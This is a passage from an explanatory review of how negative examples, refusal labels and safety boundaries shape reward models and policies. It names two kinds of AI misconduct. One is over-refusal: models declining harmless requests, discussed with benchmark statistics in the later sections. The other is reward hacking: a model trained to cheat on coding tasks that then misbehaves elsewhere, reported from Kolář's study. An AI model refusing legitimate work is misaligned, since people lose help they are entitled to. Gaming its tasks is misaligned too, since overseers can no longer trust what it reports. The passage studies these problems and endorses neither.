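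These results suggest that a judge needs examples of failures as well as descriptions of them. But all three conditions added failures from the test tasks, and none added more successes. Some of the gain may come from having any worked example of the task, and the gain might not carry over to new tasks.

Tian and colleagues argue that internet footage of accidents doesn't show which robot behaviours people would reject. They are answering the objection that vision-language models have already been trained on plenty of this footage. Their results support the argument, because GPT-5 still rewarded spills and collisions, although its training data presumably included many.

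A developer who has only successes can't measure how often the reward model accepts bad behaviour, because that requires some bad behaviour to test it on. Another suggestion for avoiding the need for failures is to estimate the model's uncertainty and distrust its scores when that uncertainty is high. This estimate may flag unusual videos, but nobody can check from successes alone whether it flags the right ones.

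### Making failures out of successes

If real failures are expensive, developers can try to make artificial ones. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, did this without filming anything new. They started with successful demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million recordings from 22 types of robot, and gave each the top score on a 1-to-5 scale. They then created lower-scoring examples in two ways.

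The first method kept the video and rewrote the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot counts as success for "put the pepper in the pot", partial progress for "place the pepper on the shelf", and failure for "clean the pot". Language models described each video, proposed new instructions and discarded examples whose scores didn't seem to fit.

The second method kept the instruction and cut the video short. If the recording stops while the robot is still holding the pepper above the pot, the task is incomplete. Both methods can produce near misses, because they change one part of a successful example and leave the rest alone.

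The team added RoboArena recordings, which contain natural failures and human scores, and trained two vision-language models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The next table shows the smaller model's average error on the five-point scale.

| Training data | Whole benchmark | RoboArena videos only |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| Successes and RoboArena | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| The same, with rewritten instructions | 1.075 | 0.813 |
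| The same, with rewritten instructions and cut videos | 0.845 | 0.806 |

Training without artificial negatives made the model considerably worse on the whole benchmark than it was before training. Every Open X-Embodiment video in that training set had a score of 5, so the model probably learned to give high scores to anything that looked like those videos. The natural failures in RoboArena didn't prevent this, presumably because they all came from a single type of robot.

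The artificial negatives fixed this problem, but they didn't help with natural failures. The error on the RoboArena videos was 0.797 without them and 0.806 with them. The failures in the rest of the benchmark came from the same rewriting and cutting process as the training data, although people had checked their scores. The improvement from 1.450 to 0.845 is therefore strong evidence that a reward model needs some negatives from each type of robot, but weak evidence that artificial negatives teach it to recognise real mistakes.

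The larger model also worked as a reward for training a real robot arm. The table shows how often the arm succeeded in 20 attempts at each task.

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

This is encouraging, since Lee and colleagues used tasks that the reward model hadn't trained on. But RoboReward and Gemini differ in many ways, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the artificial negatives contributed.

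A survey of reward models for robots, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, explains why artificial negatives may not transfer to real failures. Each way of making them teaches its own distinction:

| Artificial negative | What it teaches | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A successful video played backwards | Backward motion is bad | A robot drops an object while the video runs forwards |
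| A successful video cut short | Unfinished tasks deserve partial credit | A robot finishes the task but damages something |
| The same video with another instruction | The video should match the instruction | A robot follows most of the instruction but puts the object in the wrong place |

A reward model can also learn to detect signs of editing instead of the failure. If every failed video in the training data ended abruptly, the model could get a low error just by detecting abrupt endings.

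Some evidence supports this concern. ReWind trained on artificial failures and still rewarded the spilled nuts. In the survey's tests, RoboReward was good at filtering completed attempts but the worst at detecting lost progress. Neither of its methods for making negatives would produce examples of lost progress, but the weakness may also be due to RoboReward learning to grade whole attempts rather than individual moments.

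The same thing can happen with text. Bharadwaj and colleagues' artificial negatives lowered the weight on lists and flattery, even though the models had not overrated them. Artificial negatives work best when a developer already knows which mistake the reward model makes. Finding unforeseen mistakes requires natural failures, and Tian and colleagues suggest that robot operators could start by keeping the failures they now throw away.

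### Judging answers with a model of wrong ones

Experiments with language models can vary the negatives more precisely. Hamdan and Yuret used multiple-choice questions from a school science benchmark, such as "Which substance is a compound?", with the options sodium, chlorine, table salt and salt water. They fine-tuned one copy of a language model on questions paired with right answers, and a second copy on questions paired with wrong answers. They then scored each option by

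log P₊(answer | question) − log P₋(answer | question)

where P₊ is the probability from the copy trained on right answers and P₋ the probability from the copy trained on wrong ones. An option gets a high score if it looks more like a right answer than a wrong one. This resembles the score from a discriminator, except that the negatives are known to be wrong and not merely presumed to be.

Mistral 7B, an open model, answered 60.0% of the test questions correctly before any fine-tuning. Training on about 6,600 right answers raised this to 66.3%, and adding the same number of wrong answers raised it to 81.2%. Most of the improvement came from the first few hundred wrong answers. Increasing their number from 64 to 128 added nearly 15 percentage points, while doubling the number of right answers added less than one point on average.

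Training on right answers was almost unnecessary. Hamdan and Yuret got similar results when they replaced the copy trained on right answers with the original model, which hadn't had that training.

They also compared three types of wrong answer to the compound question:

- "Salt water", a wrong option from the same question.
- "Reduce the energy requirements", a wrong option from another science question.
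- "Is playing the piano", a wrong option from an unrelated benchmark.

More plausible wrong answers helped more, but even unrelated ones raised accuracy to about 70%, which is higher than training on right answers alone achieved.

To see why, Hamdan and Yuret tracked the probabilities of different types of answers during training. Training on right answers made right answers more likely and irrelevant ones less likely, but it hardly lowered the probability of plausible wrong ones. The copy trained on wrong answers learned to tell right answers from plausible wrong ones, although it had never seen a right answer during fine-tuning. This is the same gap as in the Berlin Wall example, where right answers alone can't rule out "accurate or long".

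Wrong answers to a few hundred questions can't contain the facts needed to answer a thousand others, so Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model already had this knowledge and that training on the negatives taught it to use that knowledge. That probably explains much of the benefit. But the training and test questions came from the same benchmark, so the second copy may also have learned how the benchmark's writers phrase wrong options. The benefit from unrelated text also suggests that the subtraction itself helps, perhaps by cancelling the advantage of phrases that are common in any context.

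These models can judge answers but can't easily write them, so the experiment is fairly direct evidence about reward models. The result supports using plausible errors as negatives. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) builds on this finding by training a separate model to produce wrong answers with plausible reasoning to use as negatives.

Another problem is that most of a long wrong answer may be right. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate 19,000 mathematical solutions that all ended in the wrong answer. On a competition benchmark, the resulting model beat Qwen's own instruction-tuned model, which scored 10%, by nearly 32 points. Across benchmarks, it came only 5–10% behind a model trained on the same number of correct solutions. Labelling a whole solution bad therefore also penalises its useful steps. A near miss avoids this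 problem if the learner can compare it with a correct solution that is otherwise the same.

### Training a policy only on its mistakes

The other language-model experiments in this section train a policy, so they are less direct evidence about what a reward model needs.

Training a model to cheat on coding tasks can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Kolář (2026), in *Emergent Alignment*, tried to prevent this. During the training, a frozen copy of the model checked the outputs for unethical behaviour. The system then generated an ethical alternative to each bad output and used the pair for DPO. A larger model gave the resulting policy an alignment score of 91, compared with 85 without any protection.

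Kolář reports that supervised fine-tuning alone, without the negative examples, was not successful. This is weak evidence because the report is one sentence with no figures. DPO also uses the good output in each pair, so even a clear result would only show that positives and negatives together work better than positives alone.

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested training without positive examples. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, using a program to check each final answer. One version of the training used only right answers, making them more likely, while another used only wrong answers, making them less likely. The table shows how many test problems each resulting policy solved at least once in a given number of attempts.

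| Training signal | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Both (a standard method, PPO) | 76.6% | 96.3% |

Learning only from wrong answers worked almost as well as learning from both right and wrong answers, and it kept the policy's solutions varied. Learning only from right answers made the policy repeat solutions it had already found, so extra attempts helped less.

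The policy can improve this way because its probabilities add up to 1. When training makes one word less likely, others must become more likely, and the update raises the score of each alternative in proportion to its current probability. Suppose a policy about to write the year the Berlin Wall fell gives 1990 a probability of 50%, 1989 (the right year) 30%, 1991 15%, and other years 5%. After one update of size 1 that penalises 1990, the probabilities are about 41%, 37%, 17% and 5%. The right year gains the most because it was already the most likely alternative.

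A less accurate policy might give 1990 a probability of 50%, 1991 45% and 1989 only 0.1%. The same update would raise 1991 to 56% and leave 1989 at 0.1%, so the most likely answer would still be wrong. Repeated penalties may eventually rule out all the wrong years, but a long problem has a practically unlimited number of wrong solutions.

In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found this weakness in practice. They repeated the experiment with two models on mathematics problems and logic puzzles, and measured accuracy after each type of training.

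| Model and task | No further training | Both | Wrong answers only | Right answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 40.8% | 71.0% | 68.7% | 70.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 32.5% | 38.6% | 36.9% | 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, puzzles | 1.5% | 42.6% | 1.5% | 24.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, puzzles | 0.8% | 21.0% | 0.0% | 13.0% |

Neither model could solve the puzzles at first, and they learned nothing from wrong answers alone. They still improved when given only right answers, because a policy that occasionally finds a solution can learn to repeat it.

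Wu and colleagues conclude that learning only from wrong answers works when a model is already good at the task. Their results don't fit this perfectly. They class Llama as weak at mathematics, yet it gained nearly as much there from wrong answers alone as from right and wrong answers together. But Llama could already solve about a third of the mathematics problems, compared with about one in a hundred of the puzzles, so the method may need only a moderate initial success rate.

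A reward model may not be able to learn from negative examples alone, even when the policy can. Its scores have no fixed total, so a function that gives every response a low score fits a dataset of bad answers perfectly. In the Berlin Wall example, rejecting both C and D leaves two possible rules, "accurate" and "accurate and long". Only a good example, A, can eliminate the second, which is too specific. Hamdan and Yuret's judge worked without training on right answers because it compared two language models, whose probabilities have a fixed total, and one of the models already favoured sensible answers.

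The checking program in Zhu and colleagues' experiment already had the right answers, and it had to separate right responses from wrong ones before training could ignore the right ones. The results show how little of that information a capable policy needs, but they don't show that people could teach a judge what is right by pointing out only what is wrong.

### The case for prohibitions

In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, Cheng (2026) uses results like these to argue that developers should spend less effort on learning what people prefer and more on learning what they reject, because prohibitions are better defined than preferences. The paper contains no new experiments.

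Whether one answer is better than another depends on who is asking, what they already know, and how they weigh qualities such as brevity and detail. These factors affect one another, so Cheng thinks no finite set of comparisons can fully describe what people prefer. By contrast, an answer either contradicts itself or doesn't, and a factual error is an error whoever is asking. Cheng argues that developers could therefore list most prohibitions and check each one separately. Every new prohibition would shrink the set of permitted responses, until nearly everything left was acceptable.

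Asking labellers what is wrong with an answer can reveal agreement that asking which answer is better would hide. The labellers who wanted a quick fact and those who were writing essays disagreed about A and B, but both groups would presumably reject C and D, because neither wants the wrong year.

Cheng also compares prohibitions with Karl Popper's account of science, in which one counterexample refutes a general claim but no number of supporting cases can prove it. This doesn't show that negative examples are more informative than positive ones, because accepting A refuted "long" and "accurate and long" just as decisively as rejecting C refuted "accurate or long". A learner needs good examples to refute rules that are too narrow and bad examples to refute rules that are too broad.

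Cheng further claims that a single "undesirable" label rules out a whole region of responses, but a label on one bad response rules out only that response until the learner generalises from it, and the learner may generalise wrongly. The artificial robot failures had this problem. A written rule such as "do not reveal private data" can rule out many responses at once.

Written prohibitions don't always prevent sycophancy. Cheng credits Anthropic's method of training models on a written constitution with reducing it, because a list of prohibitions contains no reward for agreeing with the user. But the reward that *From Constitutions to Control* fitted to Gemma's choices favoured sycophancy, although the constitution discourages it. A model can make mistakes when it applies a written rule to particular answers, and a reward fitted to its choices can reproduce them.

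The most serious difficulty is that ruling out errors doesn't identify a good response. If a language model chooses from 50,000 possible tokens at each step, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. Suppose a developer adds 100 prohibitions and each removes 99% of the remaining responses. About 10²⁷⁰ would still be left, and the prohibitions don't ensure that any of them are helpful. For example, rules against false statements, malware and private data would permit both "I don't know" and a true sentence about the Eiffel Tower in reply to a question about Berlin.

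Cheng relies on the pretrained model to choose well among the permitted responses. This is reasonable when the model can already answer the question, and Zhu and colleagues' results support it. But on Wu and colleagues' logic puzzles, the models hardly ever produced a right answer, and penalising wrong answers didn't help them find one.

Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may be hard to define by what to avoid, and proposes using prohibitions for safety, factual accuracy and consistency while learning the rest from preferences. This narrower proposal avoids the problem of answers that are permitted but unhelpful. It still depends on finding bad examples close enough to good ones to show where each prohibition ends.

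## Helpfulness as a matter of degree, safety as a boundary

Cheng's narrower proposal makes sense if helpfulness and safety are different kinds of concept, and in many ordinary cases they are. If somebody asks for ideas for a birthday party, some lists are better than others, but there is no natural point at which a list becomes helpful. The assistant should give the best one it can. If somebody asks how to get into a neighbour's house while she is away, the main question is whether an answer is acceptable at all.

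Suppose a model gives two answers to the question about the house. One explains step by step how to defeat the lock and the alarm, and the other only suggests trying the back windows. A labeller asked to choose the safer answer will choose the vague one, and training will raise its score relative to the detailed one. The record doesn't show that the vague answer is also unacceptable, and two harmless answers would produce a record of the same form. The fitted scores can't distinguish the two cases either, because comparisons determine the scores for each prompt only up to an added constant.

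Adding a refusal to the comparison helps, because it will beat both harmful answers on safety. But the developer also wants helpfulness, and may add the two scores together:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Vague suggestion | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Refusal | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The detailed instructions win. Giving safety more weight would fix this case, but it would also favour overly cautious answers to harmless questions. A developer who knew that only the refusal was acceptable could discard the other two answers before considering helpfulness.

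### Where the division breaks down

Safety has degrees too. If a model is going to give a harmful answer, the suggestion about the windows is better than the full instructions. Acceptability can also depend on who is asking. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) divides biology questions into those that models should refuse for nearly everyone, those suitable for verified researchers, and those that models should always answer.

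An answer can also be too unhelpful to accept. If the only candidates for the Berlin Wall question are C and D, which both give the wrong year, a reward model can pick the better one, but the assistant should say that it doesn't know.

Helpfulness and safety therefore both involve a ranking and a boundary, but the ranking usually matters more for helpfulness and the boundary for safety. A developer who collects only comparisons gets only the ranking in both cases.

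Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, recover the boundary by letting labellers reject every answer on offer. They give this option a score of 0 and assume that a labeller chooses answer i with probability

exp(Rᵢ) / ( 1 + Σⱼ exp(Rⱼ) )

where the 1 is exp(0), the strength of the option to reject everything. This is the tournament formula with an extra player. An answer with a score above 0 is one that labellers would choose more often than they would reject everything. The table shows two pairs of answers with the same gap between their scores.

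| Scores of the two answers | Choose the better one | Choose the worse one | Reject both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| −1 and −2 | 24% | 9% | 67% |

Among labellers who choose an answer, 73% choose the better one in both cases, so ordinary comparisons couldn't tell these pairs apart.

Annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference, a public dataset, could already mark both responses as invalid. According to Rho and Lee, the dataset's builders then left those pairs out of training, which discarded the evidence about the boundary.

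Even changing the proportion of rejections moves the boundary. Suppose labellers reject every answer in half of the cases, and a developer rebalances the data so that rejections make up only 20%. Every score then rises by log(1.6/0.4), or about 1.4, according to Rho and Lee's formula. The ranking stays the same, but an answer that should score −1 now scores 0.4 and counts as acceptable.

Rho and Lee tested the method on film reviews, where the goal was a particular sentiment. A standard system let through more than twice as many unacceptable answers when it picked the best of 32 as when it generated only one, presumably because the reward model had more chances to overrate a bad answer. Checking answers against the threshold reduced these failures by 70%. Sentiment is much simpler than safety, so the experiment mainly shows that a reward model can learn a threshold when the data contain one.

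### Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) find the boundary between safe and unsafe answers by having crowdworkers label each answer separately. The crowdworkers check an answer against 14 categories of harm and mark it safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. They also rank the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

An ordinary reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings. A separate cost model, C(x, y), learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, and gives more harmful answers higher scores. If y₁ is the more harmful answer in a pair, the pair's loss is

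−log σ( C(x, y₁) − C(x, y₂) ) − log σ( s₁ C(x, y₁) ) − log σ( s₂ C(x, y₂) )

where s is +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The first term is the usual pairwise loss, and the other two push harmful answers above 0 and harmless ones below it. Dai and colleagues point out that this is still a Bradley–Terry model. Each label acts as a comparison with an imaginary answer that lies exactly on the boundary and has a cost of 0.

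In each row of the table, this loss is 2 higher for the detailed instructions about the neighbour's house than for the vague suggestion, though both answers are harmful.

| Cost of detailed instructions | Cost of vague suggestion | Loss from the comparison | Loss from the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3 | 0.13 | 4.36 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.13 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.36 |

The comparison fits all three rows equally well, but the labels favour the last row, in which both answers are harmful. If both answers were harmless, the labels would favour the first row instead.

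*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), which proposes a different cost model, objects that the comparisons can outweigh the labels, because k answers to a prompt have k labels but k(k − 1)/2 comparisons. Six answers, for example, have 6 labels and 15 comparisons. The comparisons also force a gap in cost between two harmless answers, and the paper shows two harmless answers that the original cost model classed as unsafe.

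This objection has some force, but a cost gap between two harmless answers is not in itself an error, since costs of −1 and −3 satisfy both the comparison and the labels. The loss above also contains two label terms for every comparison, so it repeats each label as often as its answer appears in a pair. Two examples can't show how common the problem is. Dai and colleagues' tests on held-out data are more informative. Their first cost model put 95.6% of answers on the correct side of the boundary. In the next two rounds of training the figure was about 85%, possibly because the team had begun to add prompts designed to expose the model's weaknesses.

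The rankings also helped. When the team used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost instead, training reduced harm much less. This is some evidence that a policy needs to learn which harmful answers are worse, as well as which answers are harmful. A plain classifier isn't trained to distinguish the detailed instructions from the vague suggestion, so the cost falls little when the policy moves from one to the other.

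After three rounds, the share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and people also judged the answers more helpful. We can't credit all of this improvement to the cost model, because each round also added new data.

The cost model judges each answer separately, but training with it did not enforce the boundary on each answer. Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of at most 0, but found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead, with an adjustable safety margin. Suppose the margin is zero and a policy gives three answers with a cost of −3 and one with a cost of 8. The average is −0.25, so the policy meets the limit even though a quarter of its answers are seriously harmful. Averaging lets very safe answers offset harmful ones, which a boundary is supposed to prevent. *Enhancing Safety in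 Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this problem "safety compensation".

### Approval labels without comparisons

A developer could also skip the comparisons and ask people only whether they approve of each answer. If the model predicts approval with probability σ(r(x, y)), a score of 0 means that half of people would approve, and the approval data determine the additive constant that comparisons leave free.

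The developer can't use approval labels to rank answers that everybody accepts. Suppose all labellers approve of both A, the short right answer about the Berlin Wall, and B, the long one. Their approvals don't show which is better, even if 88% would choose B when shown both. Approval labels indicate degrees of quality only when labellers disagree about whether an answer is acceptable.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, use approval labels to train a policy directly. They took the idea from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. As in DPO, the implied reward r is log(π/π₀), which measures how much more likely training has made an answer. The method tries to maximise

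σ( β(r − z₀) ) for an approved answer, and

σ( β(z₀ − r) ) for a rejected one.

The reference point z₀ estimates the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, which equals the average of r over the policy's own answers. Training therefore pushes r above that average for approved answers and below it for rejected ones.

Unlike the threshold in *Safe RLHF*, this one depends on how far the policy has drifted, not on how good an answer has to be. In practice, Ethayarajh and colleagues compute one value for a whole batch of prompts, so it can't represent a stricter standard for dangerous questions. A developer who wants to filter answers by safety still needs a model trained for that purpose.

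KTO nevertheless works well for training policies. Ethayarajh and colleagues treated the preferred answer in each pair as approved and the other as rejected, an assumption they call naive, and matched or beat DPO with models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one comparison, the KTO model scored 53.5% on school mathematics problems, against 40.0% for DPO. A KTO model trained on only one answer from each pair still scored 50.0%. KTO evidently produced good policies despite the labelling errors that come from splitting pairs.

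The method may be less suitable for rare, serious mistakes. When the implied reward is far on the wrong side of z₀, the formula is nearly flat and the example has almost no effect on training. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as partly an advantage because such examples are often mislabelled, but acknowledge that the policy can also fail to learn from difficult examples it needs. A harmful answer that the policy has come to favour strongly could be one of these difficult examples. DPO's loss, by contrast, gives the most weight to the pairs that the policy gets most wrong.

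### Refusing anything that sounds dangerous

A model over-refuses when it declines requests that it should answer. Its concept of a safe answer is then over-specific.

Demonstrations can cause this if all the safety examples are refusals. Suppose contractors collect dangerous requests and write a polite refusal to each. Most of these requests will also contain alarming words, so harm and wording are confounded. The table shows how five possible rules would treat four requests: how to poison a neighbour, how to bake bread, how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program), and how to get into a neighbour's house while she is away.

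| Refuse if the request is | Poison a neighbour | Bake bread | Kill a Python process | Enter a neighbour's house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuse | Answer | Answer | Refuse |
| Alarming | Refuse | Answer | Refuse | Answer |
| Harmful or alarming | Refuse | Answer | Refuse | Refuse |
| Harmful and alarming | Refuse | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| Anything | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

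A refusal to the poisoning request fits every rule, and adding an ordinary bread recipe eliminates only the rule "refuse anything". To stop the model from refusing whatever sounds alarming, the data must include a helpful answer to the Python question. They must also include a refusal to the question about the house, or the model may learn to refuse harmful requests only when they sound alarming. Comparisons need these near misses as much as demonstrations do. If labellers only ever see refusals win on alarming prompts, a reward model can also learn to judge requests by how alarming they sound.

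In 2023, Federico Bianchi and colleagues found in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* that a few hundred safety demonstrations made a language model considerably safer, but that too many made it refuse harmless prompts that resembled dangerous ones. According to *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), XSTest was the first benchmark dedicated to over-refusal and tested models on 250 handwritten safe prompts in ten categories. A later benchmark, OR-Bench, used 80,000 prompts, and its results showed that safer models tended to over-refuse more.

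### How current models do

In developers' own tests, models now rarely give harmful responses or refuse harmless requests. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1, released in 2025, responded harmlessly to 98.76% of requests that broke the company's rules, up from 97.27% for Opus 4. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on LessWrong, reports that Opus 4.5 reached 99.78% later that year. Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests on sensitive topics, slightly more than the 0.13% for Opus 4.1.

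Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports results by topic. On single questions about suicide and self-harm, asked without a system prompt (standing instructions that a developer adds to every conversation), 0.72% of the model's responses to risky requests were harmful, and it refused 0.09% of harmless requests. For disordered eating, the figures were 3.11% and 0.01%.

Independent tests with harder prompts produced very different results. Marshall and colleagues had 15 experts write 398 biology prompts that models should refuse for general users and 144 that they should answer. Many of the harmless prompts are deliberately about risky subjects, such as virology and the general history of bioweapons. The table shows results for some of the 52 models they tested.

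| Model | Risky prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | 23.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.5% | 21.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.1% | 11–14% |
| Grok 4.20 | 19.8% | 2–5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 32.8% | about 2% or less |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.5% | about 2% or less |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.4% | about 2% or less |

Opus 4.8 refused less than 0.5 per cent of harmless requests in each of Anthropic's tests on child safety, self-harm and disordered eating, but more than 10 per cent here. The tests cover different topics, and the harmless requests here are also closer to the boundary. Over-refusal will be low on a test made mostly of easy prompts even if the boundary is badly placed, so a single over-refusal rate is hard to interpret without a description of the prompts.

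Some over-refusal may also be deliberate. If answering a dangerous request does 99 times as much harm as refusing a harmless one, a model should refuse whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1%, so most of the requests it refuses may be harmless. Whether Sonnet 4.6 refuses too much therefore depends partly on how harmful it would be to answer a dangerous request.

But caution doesn't explain all its errors. The four models that refused the most risky prompts were all versions of Claude, and 42–45% of the risky prompts they did answer came from one high-risk theme, which Marshall and colleagues don't name. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in that theme. A model that refuses harmless questions about virology but answers most prompts in a dangerous theme draws the boundary between safe and dangerous prompts in the wrong place, and making it more cautious overall would be a poor way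 to fix that.

Weidener and colleagues, at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, tried to measure this ability to discriminate. They wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests. The requests in each set share a task and differ only in the target, for example a human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and a bacterial toxin. Refusal rates across 19 models ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

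Youden's J is the share of dangerous requests a model refuses minus the share of harmless requests it refuses. A model that refuses 90% of both scores 0, while one that refuses 80% of the dangerous requests and 5% of the harmless ones scores 0.75. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, though it ranked seventh for refusals overall. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, with no improvement in catching dual-use requests.

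However, both benchmarks measure whole products, so they are only indirect evidence about what reward models learned. When Marshall and colleagues retested Gemini 3.1 Pro a few weeks later, the share of risky prompts it answered had fallen from 54.5% to 26.5%, while the share of harmless prompts it answered had hardly changed. Nearly all its refusals now came from API filters, and none had before. Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8% of the strict refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same policy code, and they suspect that these refusals came from a small set of standard templates.

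### Rules, rubrics and contrasting cases

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures safety mainly by the "safe completion rate", the share of cases in which the model's response and actions comply with the company's safety policies. A model can comply without refusing, for example by giving general information and leaving out the dangerous details. The measure therefore draws the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable answers, rather than between prompts.

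That is a better fit for many topics. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that models declined about 95% of prompts about violent crime but only 47% of requests for specialised advice. Some of that difference is probably appropriate, because a careful answer to a medical or legal question can be both safe and useful.

OpenAI also sets different boundaries for different users. It trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk, and its policies set stricter limits for under-18s on subjects such as eating disorders and sexual content. A reward model can learn these boundaries only if its input includes information about the user. OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors while refusing fewer harmless ones.

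Anthropic grades long conversations with a separate rubric for each area of risk, and its policy experts also read transcripts. After the experts found that Opus 5 sometimes suggested substitute methods of self-harm, the company added instructions against this to the system prompt of its consumer app. Without a system prompt, the model responded appropriately throughout 69% of test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 90% in the app. Each figure has a margin of error of about 9 points, but the difference is large enough to suggest that written rules can change a model's safety boundary without retraining.

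A model that refuses harmful requests more reliably can also refuse more harmless ones. Anthropic found that, on cybersecurity tasks in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

Rules also need examples to show how they apply to difficult cases. The failures that Anthropic's experts found in Opus 5 often involved requests for harmful content that were worded harmlessly, as fiction or as a mock-up. When a tester asked the model to research child grooming tactics, it gave a detailed account intended for prevention and refused only when later messages made the bad intent clear. Anthropic thought it should have been more cautious from the start. But a child-protection worker could have sent the same first message, so no single label on that exchange could be right for both people.

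## Experiments with each signal and with both

If helpfulness depends mostly on how responses rank and safety mostly on whether they cross a boundary, training on comparisons should improve a model's judgment of helpfulness more than its judgment of safety. In 2021 Askell and colleagues found a pattern much like this when they trained some language models on good responses alone and others on pairs of good and bad responses, then tested how well each model could tell good responses from bad ones.

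### Training with and without the losing answer

The experiments compared three training objectives. Imitation learning trains a model on the good response in each pair and ignores the other. Binary discrimination trains it to separate correct responses from incorrect ones. Ranked preference modelling trains it to score the better of two responses higher, where responses can fall anywhere on a long scale of quality. The last two objectives used the same pairwise loss, so they differed only in the data.

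The team used an imitation-trained model as a judge by computing the average log-probability per token it gave each response and counting the response with the higher average as its choice. A total would have penalized long responses, because every extra token lowers it. The test compares the two kinds of judge unusually directly, because both learned from the same pairs and nobody trained a policy with either.

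| Dataset | Group | What the judge has to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Code Correctness | Binary | A Python function that passes its tests |
| Lambada | Binary | The correct completion of a passage |
| Commonsense Morality, Deontology, Justice and Virtue | Binary | An acceptable action, a reasonable statement or an accurate description of a character |
| Learn to Summarize | Ranked | The summary that a trained worker preferred |
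| HellaSwag | Ranked | The most sensible continuation of an event |
| Utilitarianism | Ranked | The more pleasant of two scenarios |

The team used models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. On all three ranked datasets, preference modelling did much better than imitation, and its lead often grew with model size. On the six binary datasets, the two methods did about equally well. The pattern also held within one collection of ethics questions, which supplied four of the binary datasets and one of the ranked ones.

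Askell and colleagues' explanation is that a developer who uses imitation on ranked data must either imitate only the very best responses, which leaves little data, or imitate many responses of lower quality.

The Berlin Wall example shows how the second option goes wrong. Suppose a policy usually gives C, the long wrong answer, and people compare random pairs of its answers. They prefer B to A, A to C and C to D. The table shows how often each answer wins, excluding pairs of identical answers. The last column shows what happens if people instead accept or reject each answer based on whether the year is right.

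| Answer | Share of the policy's answers | Share of winning answers | Share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: accurate, short | 5% | 17% | 50% |
| B: accurate, long | 5% | 17% | 50% |
| C: inaccurate, long | 60% | 66% | 0% |
| D: inaccurate, short | 30% | 0% | 0% |

C wins most often because it is usually compared with D. A model that imitated the winners would therefore rate C highest, while a model trained on the pairs would rate it below A and B, because C loses to both. With accept-or-reject labels, this problem does not arise, and imitating the accepted answers is enough to separate right from wrong.

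The binary result is less secure than the ranked one. Imitation had an advantage on two of the six datasets, since the code models had already trained on a lot of Python and Lambada closely resembles ordinary next-word prediction. Another study from the same year, on mathematics problems, found that a verifier gained more from extra data than imitation did. Askell and colleagues suggest that the results differed because that study had only thousands of problems to learn from, while they had millions of Python files. They also acknowledge that a loss designed for pairs isn't the natural way to learn whether a single response is correct, so a better discriminator might have learned more from the negative examples.

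A safety judge may still need bad examples despite the binary result. The wrong answers in these tests were ordinary ones, whereas training pushes a policy toward unusual answers that the judge overrates. There was a hint of this even in the code experiment, where letting the preference model choose from more samples sometimes made its top choice less likely to be correct.

### A later test on preferred answers alone

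*Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (Cai, Yuan and colleagues, 2025; not the team behind RARO) makes a similar comparison. Its method, AVA, fits a reward model together with a small language model and ties each token's reward to the language model's scores. One version learns from whole pairs and another only from the preferred answers. The table shows how often each reward model scored the preferred answer higher, for two small base models.

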